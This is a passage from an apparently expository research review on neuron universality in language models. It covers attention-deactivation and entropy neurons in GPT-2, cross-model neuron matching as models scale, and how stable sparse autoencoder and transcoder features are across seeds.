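Gating also differs from predicting tokens. A gating neuron affects token scores indirectly, by changing how another component works, such as an attention head or the final normalisation step. A neuron that suppresses year tokens by lowering their scores directly is therefore not gating.

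Almost every neuron affects the final normalisation a little, so researchers need to measure how much of a neuron's effect passes through it. They can do this by removing the neuron while holding the other component, here the normalisation, fixed. Suppose that removing a neuron changes the loss by 0.010 on average, but by only 0.002 if the normalisation keeps its original scale. About 80% of the effect then passes through the normalisation, so the neuron's main effect is gating.

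### Switching off an attention head

At each position, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from that position and every earlier one. The comparisons give scores, and a softmax turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. The head then outputs

o = W_O Σₛ Aₛ vₛ

where Aₛ is the share of attention on position s, vₛ is a value vector computed from that position, and W_O is a learned matrix.

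The beginning-of-sequence token's contribution, W_O v, is the same vector in every passage. In the median attention head of GPT-2 medium, this vector is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. A head that puts all its attention on this token therefore adds very little to the residual stream.

A head's attention shares must add up to 1, so more attention on the beginning-of-sequence token means less on the other tokens. The table shows a hypothetical head that can attend to three tokens, before and after a neuron adds 3 to the first token's score.

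| Token | Score before | Attention before | Score after | Attention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of sequence | 2 | 66.5% | 5 | 97.6% |
| "Canada" | 1 | 24.5% | 1 | 1.8% |
| "the" | 0 | 9.0% | 0 | 0.7% |

The two words' combined share of the attention drops from 33.5% to 2.4%, but "Canada" still gets 2.7 times as much as "the". The neuron weakens the head's output without changing which words the head favours.

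To find neurons that might do this, Gurnee and colleagues computed a score for each pair of a neuron and a head:

h = w_outᵀ W_Qᵀ k

Here w_out is the neuron's output weights scaled to length 1, W_Q is the matrix that produces the head's queries, and k is the key of the beginning-of-sequence token. A positive h suggests that the neuron increases the head's attention to that token, and a negative h suggests a decrease. But h is only a rough guide, because a neuron that raised every token's attention score equally would leave the attention unchanged.

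They therefore tested some of the neurons by path ablation, which deletes a neuron's contribution from the input of one head and leaves the rest of the model alone. Their main example is neuron 3594 in layer 4 (L4.3594, counting layers from zero), which had the highest score in its layer for head 0 in layer 5. When they deleted the neuron's positive activations, the head attended less to the beginning-of-sequence token and the head's output grew. They call L4.3594 an attention-deactivation neuron. They show five more neurons that switch heads off or on. Three of these neurons are in layer 14 and act on the same head in layer 15.

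These experiments are good evidence that single neurons can control heads, since each deletion affected only one connection. But GPT-2 medium has 384 heads and 98,304 neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues don't estimate how many of those neurons are gates. They also measured the effect on the head, not on the model's predictions, so the importance of this control is unknown.

The 105 neurons that respond to the beginning-of-sequence token itself may help produce the key and the short value vector that make the switch possible. But their activation on this token never changes, so they can't turn a head off in one sentence and on in another.

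### Flattening the prediction

The other kind of gate controls the model's confidence. The last-layer neuron that Gurnee and colleagues noticed for its large weights is neuron 945 of GPT-2 medium (L23.945). Its weights were the 15th-largest in the model, yet its direct effect on the next-token scores varied less from token to token than any other neuron's. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the neuron seemed to do almost nothing despite its large weights.

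They traced its effect to the normalisation before the unembedding:

p = softmax(W_U LayerNorm(x))

LayerNorm(x) = (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε)

where x is the final residual stream vector and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The denominator is the normalisation scale. If a neuron adds a large component to x in a direction that W_U nearly ignores, that component hardly affects the scores directly, but it increases the variance of x. The normalisation then divides everything by a larger number, including the parts of x that W_U does use.

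For example, if three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. Doubling the scale halves the scores to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The order stays the same, but the entropy, a measure of how spread out the prediction is, rises from 0.44 to 0.83 nats. A component at right angles to the rest of x doubles the scale if it is about 1.7 times as long as the rest.

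Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at various values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Larger activations greatly increased the normalisation scale and the entropy, while the rank of the correct token stayed mostly the same. The loss rose or fell depending on whether the model had been overconfident or underconfident. They call such neurons entropy neurons.

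L23.945 has an opposite neuron one layer earlier, L22.2882. Their output weights have a cosine similarity of −0.886, and increasing the activation of L22.2882 lowered the scale and the entropy. GPT-2 small has a more striking pair of this kind.

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" cautions that fixing a neuron at chosen values doesn't show how the model uses it on ordinary text. In some cases, raising the activation of the entropy neuron, L23.945, lowered the entropy. A neuron that writes in the opposite direction may explain this. Suppose x has a component of −4 along the direction L23.945 writes to, and the rest of x has a length of 3, so the total length is 5. If L23.945 adds 2, the component becomes −2 and the total length falls to 3.6, which makes the prediction more confident. If it adds 10, the component becomes 6 and the total length rises to 6.7, which makes the prediction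 less confident.

### Tests on more models

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested how much of the effect passes through the normalisation. They chose six neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small that had large weights but little direct effect on the scores. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, first normally and then with the normalisation scale held at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, the change was much smaller when the scale was fixed, and in some cases it almost disappeared.

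Stolfo and colleagues also decomposed GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix, which turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 scores. They found that about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional space had almost no effect on the scores. The entropy neurons write almost entirely to these directions, which together are called an effective null space.

The mechanism also appears in models other than GPT-2, but its strength varies. The normalisation accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Meta's LLaMA2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia models and Google's Gemma 2B. If a neuron counts as a gating neuron only when gating is its main effect, the entropy neurons in GPT-2 small qualify, but those in Pythia and Gemma typically don't.

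Dropout may be one reason for the difference. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether training used dropout. In the version with dropout, the weakest directions of the unembedding had even less effect on the scores, so entropy neurons could write to them with less direct effect on the output. All the GPT-2 runs that Gurnee and colleagues compared used dropout, which may have favoured entropy neurons in every run.

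*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports a further test, using versions of GPT-2 that work without layer normalisation. In the ordinary GPT-2 medium, removing the three strongest entropy neurons changed the entropy far more than the loss and had little effect on which tokens the model predicted. With these neurons removed, the versions with and without normalisation had the same average entropy, as expected if the neurons work by changing the normalisation scale. Their losses still differed by about 0.06, so removing normalisation does more than disable these neurons.

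### What activates an entropy neuron

An entropy neuron can respond to a recognisable property of the text, such as repetition. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 100-token passages, each followed by an exact repeat. Models usually predict repeated text very confidently, because attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next. During the repeat, the average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

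The strongest was neuron 2378 in the last layer. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped its activation from rising above its average in the first half, the entropy during the repeat fell by up to 70%. In natural text with short repeated phrases, the reduction was up to 20%. The neuron seems to work as a hedge. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents a very large loss when a confident prediction is wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes" with high confidence, and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

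They also forced the most important induction head to attend only to the beginning-of-sequence token, which is how attention-deactivation neurons turn heads off. The neuron's average activation during the repeat fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average during repeats, the activation fell only to about 8. Most of the head's influence seems to come from a general signal that text is repeating, rather than from the particular words.

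This neuron could have a fairly simple trigger, "the text is repeating", and still be a gate. It could recur across runs because repetition is an important feature, because every run has a final normalisation to control, or both.

### Found by their weights, not by matching

Gurnee and colleagues found the gating neurons by searching the weights of a single run, so none of this shows that these neurons belong to the 1 to 5% whose activations have close matches in other runs.

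| Neuron in GPT-2 medium | How they found it | What it controls | Reported excess correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L23.945 | Large weights but very little direct effect on scores | Final normalisation (raises entropy) | None |
| L22.2882 | Output weights nearly opposite to those of L23.945 | Final normalisation (lowers entropy) | None |
| L4.3594 | Highest score in its layer for one attention head | Head 0 in layer 5 | None |

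Neither the paper's text nor its captions give an excess correlation for any of the named gates, so their place in the universal fraction is unproven. This is easy to miss because the caption of the first figure includes the entropy neurons among the "universal neurons in GPT2 models", and the conclusion says that some universal neurons modulate entropy or control attention heads. The researchers released their code and data, so checking whether the gates are universal should be fairly easy.

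In the same paper, Gurnee and colleagues say their study of weights concerns "a more abstract form of universality". Neurons in different training runs can play the same role without having similar activations. For example, two runs might each have an entropy neuron that flattens the prediction, but if one activates on repeated text and the other on rare names, their activations would hardly correlate.

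Neurons in different runs can also activate similarly but have different roles. Two neurons might both activate after a comma, but one might switch off an attention head while the other raises the score of "and". They would match closely, because the correlation doesn't include output weights. Even a high excess correlation for L4.3594 would show only that other runs have neurons with similar activations, not that those neurons switch off a head.

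Some universal gates may still be among the unlabelled neurons, since the automatic tests that sorted universal neurons into families check for properties of the text. In the published version, Gurnee and colleagues note that attention-deactivation neurons could be hard to interpret because they perform an action inside the model instead of representing something in the input.

### Late neurons that act on tokens

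The evidence about what universal neurons do is better for the later layers of GPT-2 medium. Almost all the universal neurons in those layers act directly on token scores, and Gurnee and colleagues distinguish three types.

| Type | Effect on scores | How the effects are distributed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction neuron | Raises a related group of tokens | High kurtosis, positive skew | Raises years between 1700 and 2050 |
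| Suppression neuron | Lowers a related group of tokens | High kurtosis, negative skew | Lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis |
| Partition neuron | Raises one part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest | High variance | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the others |

These neurons act directly on the scores, so they aren't gates by the definition used here. If entropy neurons are universal, they are probably among the few exceptions in the late layers. But the measurements can't completely rule out an overlap, because kurtosis and skew don't depend on the size of the effects. A neuron with tiny effects on the scores could still look like a prediction or suppression neuron.

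A suppression neuron that lowers the scores of years activates much more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain, and keep the model from becoming too confident. Suppression neurons would then resemble entropy neurons, except that they reduce confidence in one group of tokens rather than in general.

Stolfo and colleagues found another type between the two, which they call token frequency neurons. These raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. They can make a prediction less confident by moving it towards the overall token frequencies. Because they change the scores directly, they regulate confidence without being gates. Researchers therefore can't identify a gate by its function alone and have to establish how its effect reaches the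 output.

### A pattern that repeats in all five runs

Gurnee and colleagues measured the shift from prediction to suppression neurons near the end of GPT-2 medium in every run, so the evidence that this shift recurs is stronger than the evidence that the gates do. But the shift concerns the whole population of neurons, including those that aren't universal.

Suppose the last layer of run a has 100 suppression neurons, mainly for years and punctuation, and the last layer of run b has 100 mainly for pronouns and single digits. The two layers could have the same distributions of skew and kurtosis without sharing any neurons. The repeated sequence shows that training divides functions between layers in a similar way each time, but not that the same neurons recur across runs.

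The universal neurons provide the missing matches, but only for activations. A universal neuron in run a that lowers the scores of years has close counterparts in other runs that activate on much the same text, but Gurnee and colleagues don't report whether each counterpart also lowers those scores. Researchers could easily check this because all the runs have the same vocabulary. They could compute the effects of a neuron and its counterpart on all 50,257 tokens and correlate the two lists.

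### How far the evidence supports shared roles

Entropy neurons are the best support for the idea that neurons recur because they have to control the same component, since they control the final normalisation in separately trained models. Stolfo and colleagues evidently studied OpenAI's original GPT-2 small, since they had no access to its training text. Gurnee and colleagues found their pair of entropy neurons in a replication. Neurons with this role have therefore appeared in at least two separately trained copies of GPT-2 small, as well as in other model families.

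But the choice of neurons limits what this agreement can show. In both studies, the researchers looked for neurons with large weights and little direct effect on the scores, so they would have found the role whether or not the neurons had similar triggers. They also didn't compare activations between the two copies. The evidence favours a recurring role. It is plausible that the neurons themselves also recur, but this is untested.

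For attention-deactivation neurons, the evidence is weaker still, because all the examples come from one run. Even if all eight gates that Gurnee and colleagues identify in GPT-2 medium were universal, they would make up only 0.6% of its 1,253 universal neurons. Nobody has counted all the gates, so the true share could be much higher, but there is currently no evidence that most universal neurons are gating neurons.

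### What a direct test would compare

A direct test would find gates in all five runs by the same method, first identifying them from their weights and then confirming their effects by intervention. Researchers could then use each gate's excess correlation to check whether gates are universal more often than similar neurons in the same layer. The comparison neurons should have weights of about the same size, because universal neurons tend to have large weights and the search for entropy neurons selects for large weights.

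Checking only the three named neurons would not be enough. About 1.3% of neurons in GPT-2 medium are universal, so three neurons chosen at random would have a 96% chance of including no universal ones. Finding none among the three gates would therefore be weak evidence about whether gates tend to be universal. If 20 of 100 gates were universal, compared with two or three of 100 similar neurons, that would be strong evidence that gating and universality are related.

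The researchers would also have to check that matched neurons have the same function. This is simplest for entropy neurons, because each run has only one final normalisation. They could remove the counterpart in run b twice, first letting the normalisation scale change and then holding it fixed, to see whether most of the neuron's effect also passes through the scale in that run.

Testing attention-deactivation neurons across runs would require matching the attention heads first. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares heads across seeds by their attention scores. Because these scores describe relations between tokens, they are comparable when two runs process the same text, even though the runs' internal vectors point in different directions. If L4.3594 has a counterpart in run b, researchers could test whether that counterpart switches off the head that best matches head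 0 in layer 5. They could then repeat the test for many such neurons and see whether those whose heads have close matches are more likely to be universal.

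## Whether the result depends on model size or on comparing neurons

Model size alone can't determine the share of neurons that are universal. The share is 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.27% in GPT-2 medium, but Pythia-160M, which is about as small as GPT-2 small, has about the same share as GPT-2 medium.

### What sets GPT-2 small apart

Size could still be part of the explanation. GPT-2 medium might have a lower share because it is larger. Pythia-160M might have a lower share because it differs from GPT-2 small in its training data, position encoding and lack of dropout. The two low shares would then be nearly equal by coincidence. PolyPythias, the collection with ten training runs per model size, would allow a cleaner test because its models of different sizes share all three properties.

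Pythia-160M has about 1,070 fewer universal neurons than GPT-2 small, and position encoding alone probably explains little of that gap. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream, where first-layer neurons can read it, while Pythia handles position inside its attention heads. Pythia-160M may therefore lack some of GPT-2's position neurons, but these are only one of several families of universal neurons. Nobody has measured the separate effects of data and dropout.

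The remaining difference is redundancy. GPT-2 small has more neurons that closely resemble another neuron in the same run, and the search by Gurnee and colleagues can count every one of them. For redundancy to explain why GPT-2 small has more universal neurons than the other models, it would need only about 1.2 times as many neurons per recurring behaviour as GPT-2 medium, but 3.3 times as many as Pythia-160M. The first ratio is plausible, the second much less so. A matching rule that counts each group of duplicates about once would show how much of each gap remains without redundancy.

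### Matching neurons between model families

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* compares models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, which avoids the expense of training large models several times. The researchers correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other on about 10 million tokens of the Pile, and kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's best match.

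Different model families split text into tokens differently, so the researchers use only the token boundaries that both models share. If one model receives "Canada" as one token and the other receives "Can" and "ada", the researchers average the second model's two activations before comparing.

| | Excess correlation | Mutual best match |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Runs that differ only in their seed | Families that differ in data, design and tokens |
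| Minimum similarity | Average of 0.5 above the baseline | None |
| Random baseline | Subtracted | Not used |
| Duplicates | All can count | At most one for each counterpart |

The mutual rule is stricter about duplicates but more lenient about similarity, since two neurons can be each other's best match with a correlation of only 0.2. Even if all the correlations were independent random numbers, about half of the neurons would have a mutual best match.

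The researchers therefore repeated the search after shuffling the text positions in one model, so that each neuron kept its activations but they no longer lined up with its counterpart's activations on the same text. Only 20 to 100 matches remained, and their number did not grow systematically with model size. Untrained networks also produced few matches and no trend with size. Nearly all the matches in trained models must come from shared responses to the text, although some of these may be only loosely similar.

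### More matched neurons but a smaller share

The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters, or 40 thousand to 2 million neurons. In every combination of families, the number of matched neurons grew roughly as

number of matches = c · N^α

where N is the average number of neurons in the models, c is a constant, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the number of neurons therefore gives 1.4 to 1.6 times as many matches, while their share of all neurons falls by 19 to 29%.

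These curves fit the data very closely, but each has only three to six points, so they can't establish the exact form of the growth. The direction is more certain, because the exponent stayed in a similar range when the researchers accepted more than one nearest neighbour, and neurons shared by three families followed the same pattern. A feature found once in a million tokens appears only about ten times in the sample, so if larger models have more neurons for such rare features, the search could miss some of them and underestimate the growth.

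The step from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium shows how much the two measures disagree.

| Measure | Change in number | Share in medium relative to small |
|---|---|---|
| Excess correlation across seeds | Falls by 18% | 31% |
| Mutual best match, if α is 0.5 to 0.7 | Rises by 63 to 99% | 61 to 75% |

By both measures, a smaller share of neurons recur in the larger model. The number of recurring neurons is also lower in the larger model, but only when measured by excess correlation. This difference between the measures may be due to the many near-duplicate neurons in GPT-2 small. However, the measures differ in so many other ways that we can't single out redundancy as the cause.

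Matched neurons are also more selective in larger models. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average kurtosis of their effects on tokens rose with model size, while the average for the other neurons stayed close to that of a bell curve.

The researchers found a similar divergence in vision models, where they asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron shared a single visual feature. As the models grew, the answer was yes more often for matched neurons and less often for the others. GPT-5.4 is an imperfect judge, but it evidently can detect what activates a neuron. After seeing a neuron's top images, it predicted with 79% accuracy which new images would activate the neuron, compared with 50% for guessing.

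### What this means for the importance account

The researchers explain both trends with a version of the importance account. They rank features by importance and assume that the feature at rank r has importance wᵣ = r^−β, with β greater than 1. Each feature also has an isolation score, sᵣ, which is the variance it contributes to its best neuron divided by the variance from everything else. The network chooses these scores to maximise

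Σᵣ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. Because of the logarithm, making a poorly isolated feature cleaner is worth more than purifying one that is already clean. The solution is

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. In large networks, the cutoff grows in proportion to N^(1/β).

The table shows what share of its best neuron's variance a feature supplies in two hypothetical networks with β = 2.

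| Rank of the feature | Smaller network (r₀ = 10) | Larger network (r₀ = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 75% | 94% |
| 10 | 0% | 75% |
| 15 | 0% | 44% |

Moving the cutoff from 10 to 20 requires about 4.5 times as many neurons, but the number of features that supply more than half of a neuron's variance only doubles, from 7 to 14. By this looser definition, the larger network has more dedicated neurons, and they are cleaner, but they make up a smaller share of its neurons.

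This removes one difficulty for the importance account, which seemed to predict more universal neurons in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small. But it is not strong evidence for the account, because nobody measured how steeply importance falls in these models. The observed exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2, but almost any growth slower than that of the number of neurons would have fitted some value of β. The researchers' simulations reproduced the predicted growth, which confirms their mathematics but not their assumption about importance.

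The model also makes a more demanding prediction, that the average isolation of matched neurons should grow as N^((β−1)/β). The exponents for their number and their isolation should therefore add up to 1. If the number grows as N^0.6, for example, isolation should grow as N^0.4. The measurements show only that selectivity increases, and they use kurtosis, which is not the same quantity as isolation.

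The results count against the vocabulary as the main reason that neurons recur, because the number of recurring neurons kept growing instead of leveling off in models with up to 2 million neurons. The matched neurons also were not consistently concentrated near the input and output. Chance explains the results little better, because it predicts a falling share of recurring neurons only if the number of features grows faster than the number of neurons.

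An exception among the vision models suggests that the training method matters too. Matches between image generators and DINOv2, a family of image-recognition models, increased with model size as usual, but matches with its successor, DINOv3, did not increase steadily. DINOv3's training encourages its intermediate layers to keep statistical properties from earlier in training, and the researchers suspect this changes how features are arranged over neurons. If so, the number of neurons that recur doesn't depend only on how important the features are.

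### Learned features that turn out to be neurons

A critic could object that neurons are the wrong unit to compare in models of any size, because a feature can recur across models without having its own neuron. Researchers usually look for such features by training a dictionary of directions on a model's activations.

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are two kinds of dictionary. A transcoder predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, using a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. In both kinds, a feature is built much like a neuron, with an encoder direction that determines what activates it and a decoder direction that it adds to the output.

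*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that many transcoder features reproduce individual neurons of the original model. The paper examined 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and counted the features whose encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the weights of the same neuron. In the second half of each model's layers, these features made up between 14 and 59% of the active features, and about half in most of the Gemma and Qwen models.

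To test whether neuron-aligned features reappear, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two sparse autoencoders on the output of one feed-forward layer in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The autoencoders had 262,144 features each and differed only in their random seed. A feature counted as aligned with a neuron if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.5, ignoring sign, to that neuron's output weights. It counted as recurring if the other autoencoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 to its own.

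| Features | Share of the dictionary | Number | Share that recurred | Number that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with a neuron | 4.39% | about 11,500 | 83.4% | about 9,600 |
| Not aligned | 95.61% | about 250,600 | 1.20% | about 3,000 |

About three-quarters of the recurring features were therefore aligned with a neuron. Both autoencoders could have used any directions in the layer's output, but they used so many of the same neurons' directions that this is evidence those directions are special.

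The two autoencoders in this experiment had different seeds, but both learned from the same copy of Gemma, with the same 10,240 neurons in the layer, so the second could find neuron 17 again. The result shows that some neuron directions are special within one model, but not that the same neurons appear in another.

Neurons that a dictionary finds are probably far more common than universal neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with about 256,000 features on the same Gemma layer, 93% of the layer's neurons had output weights that closely matched the decoder of at least one feature. The share of universal neurons in Gemma is unknown, but in GPT-2 it is only 1 to 5%.

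### Why the other features did not recur

The other features could still be meaningful despite the low recurrence rate of 1.20%. The neuron-aligned features were active about 14 times as often, which may have made them easier to find. A fair comparison would use features that are equally active.

Some of the other features had also barely been learned. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each feature's final encoder with its random starting point in a TopK transcoder, which allows only a fixed number of active features per token. The median cosine similarity was close to zero for neuron features but 0.48 for the rest. Two unrelated directions in a space this large typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so many features still pointed partly in their starting direction. Dictionaries with different starting points would therefore differ in these features.

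The pattern changed with the type of transcoder. In a JumpReLU transcoder, each feature has its own learned threshold for becoming active. At the same width of about 262,000 features, both types had similar numbers of neuron features, but the JumpReLU transcoder had many more recurring features.

| Type of transcoder | Features aligned with a neuron | Features that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | about 14,000 | about 21,000 |
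| JumpReLU | about 13,000 | about 67,000 |

At least 54,000 of the recurring JumpReLU features were therefore not aligned with any neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain them. These features are a serious problem for the idea that only neurons have a stable place in a model, because a different way of training the dictionary repeatedly finds many other directions.

Other studies show that recurrence depends strongly on the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reported that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and TopK autoencoders overlapped less than an older type that penalises the total size of the activations.

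In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) changed only the number of features that could be active per token. The share of features that recurred in all three of their autoencoders fell from 64% with 64 active features to 3% with 256.

| Study | Model | Features in the dictionary | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues, 64 active features | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64% |
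| Lim and colleagues, 256 active features | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 3% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% on average |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski, autoencoders | Gemma 3 4B | 262,144 | 4.8% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different layers and matching rules. Some required only the decoders to match, which is easier than matching both encoder and decoder. Still, the results range from 3 to 75%, so one dictionary isn't enough to determine how many reproducible features a model has.

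### What remains of the different-axes account

The extreme form of the different-axes account implies that single neurons are no more special than any other direction in a layer. The rediscovered neurons are good evidence against that for Gemma, as the random mixtures were for GPT-2.

The same study supports a milder version, in which many features are each spread over a few neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well neurons in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B detect 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". They scored detection by the probability that a random example of the pair ranks above a random near miss, such as "security" after another word. The average score was between 0.85 and 0.89 with one neuron, depending on the layer, and 0.98 or 0.99 with eight.

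Yet the text that most activated the best single neuron never contained the word pair, while the text that most activated the best transcoder feature contained it for 76% of the pairs. The neurons together therefore hold the information, although none seems to be dedicated to it. This doesn't prove that Gemma uses the pairs as features, because a detector can extract information that the model doesn't use.

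Evidence from dictionaries trained with different random seeds is mixed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that their unstable features shared a reproducible subspace. They also built artificial data with known features confined to a few dimensions. Their autoencoders recovered the right subspace but not the individual features, as the different-axes account would predict.

Similarly, Lim and colleagues expected features with many close neighbours in the dictionary to be less stable, because a crowded region leaves more freedom to choose directions. They found that these features were more stable, and that the matched features were active on nearly the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. Crowding therefore doesn't necessarily make the choice of directions arbitrary.

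All of these dictionary experiments hold the language model fixed, but the account is about what changes when the model is retrained. Training dictionaries on several PolyPythias runs would test the account and could also show whether dense features recur. If "on" had its own neuron in one run and eight partial ones in another, that would be direct evidence for different axes. If it had its own neuron in every run, the account would not apply to that feature.
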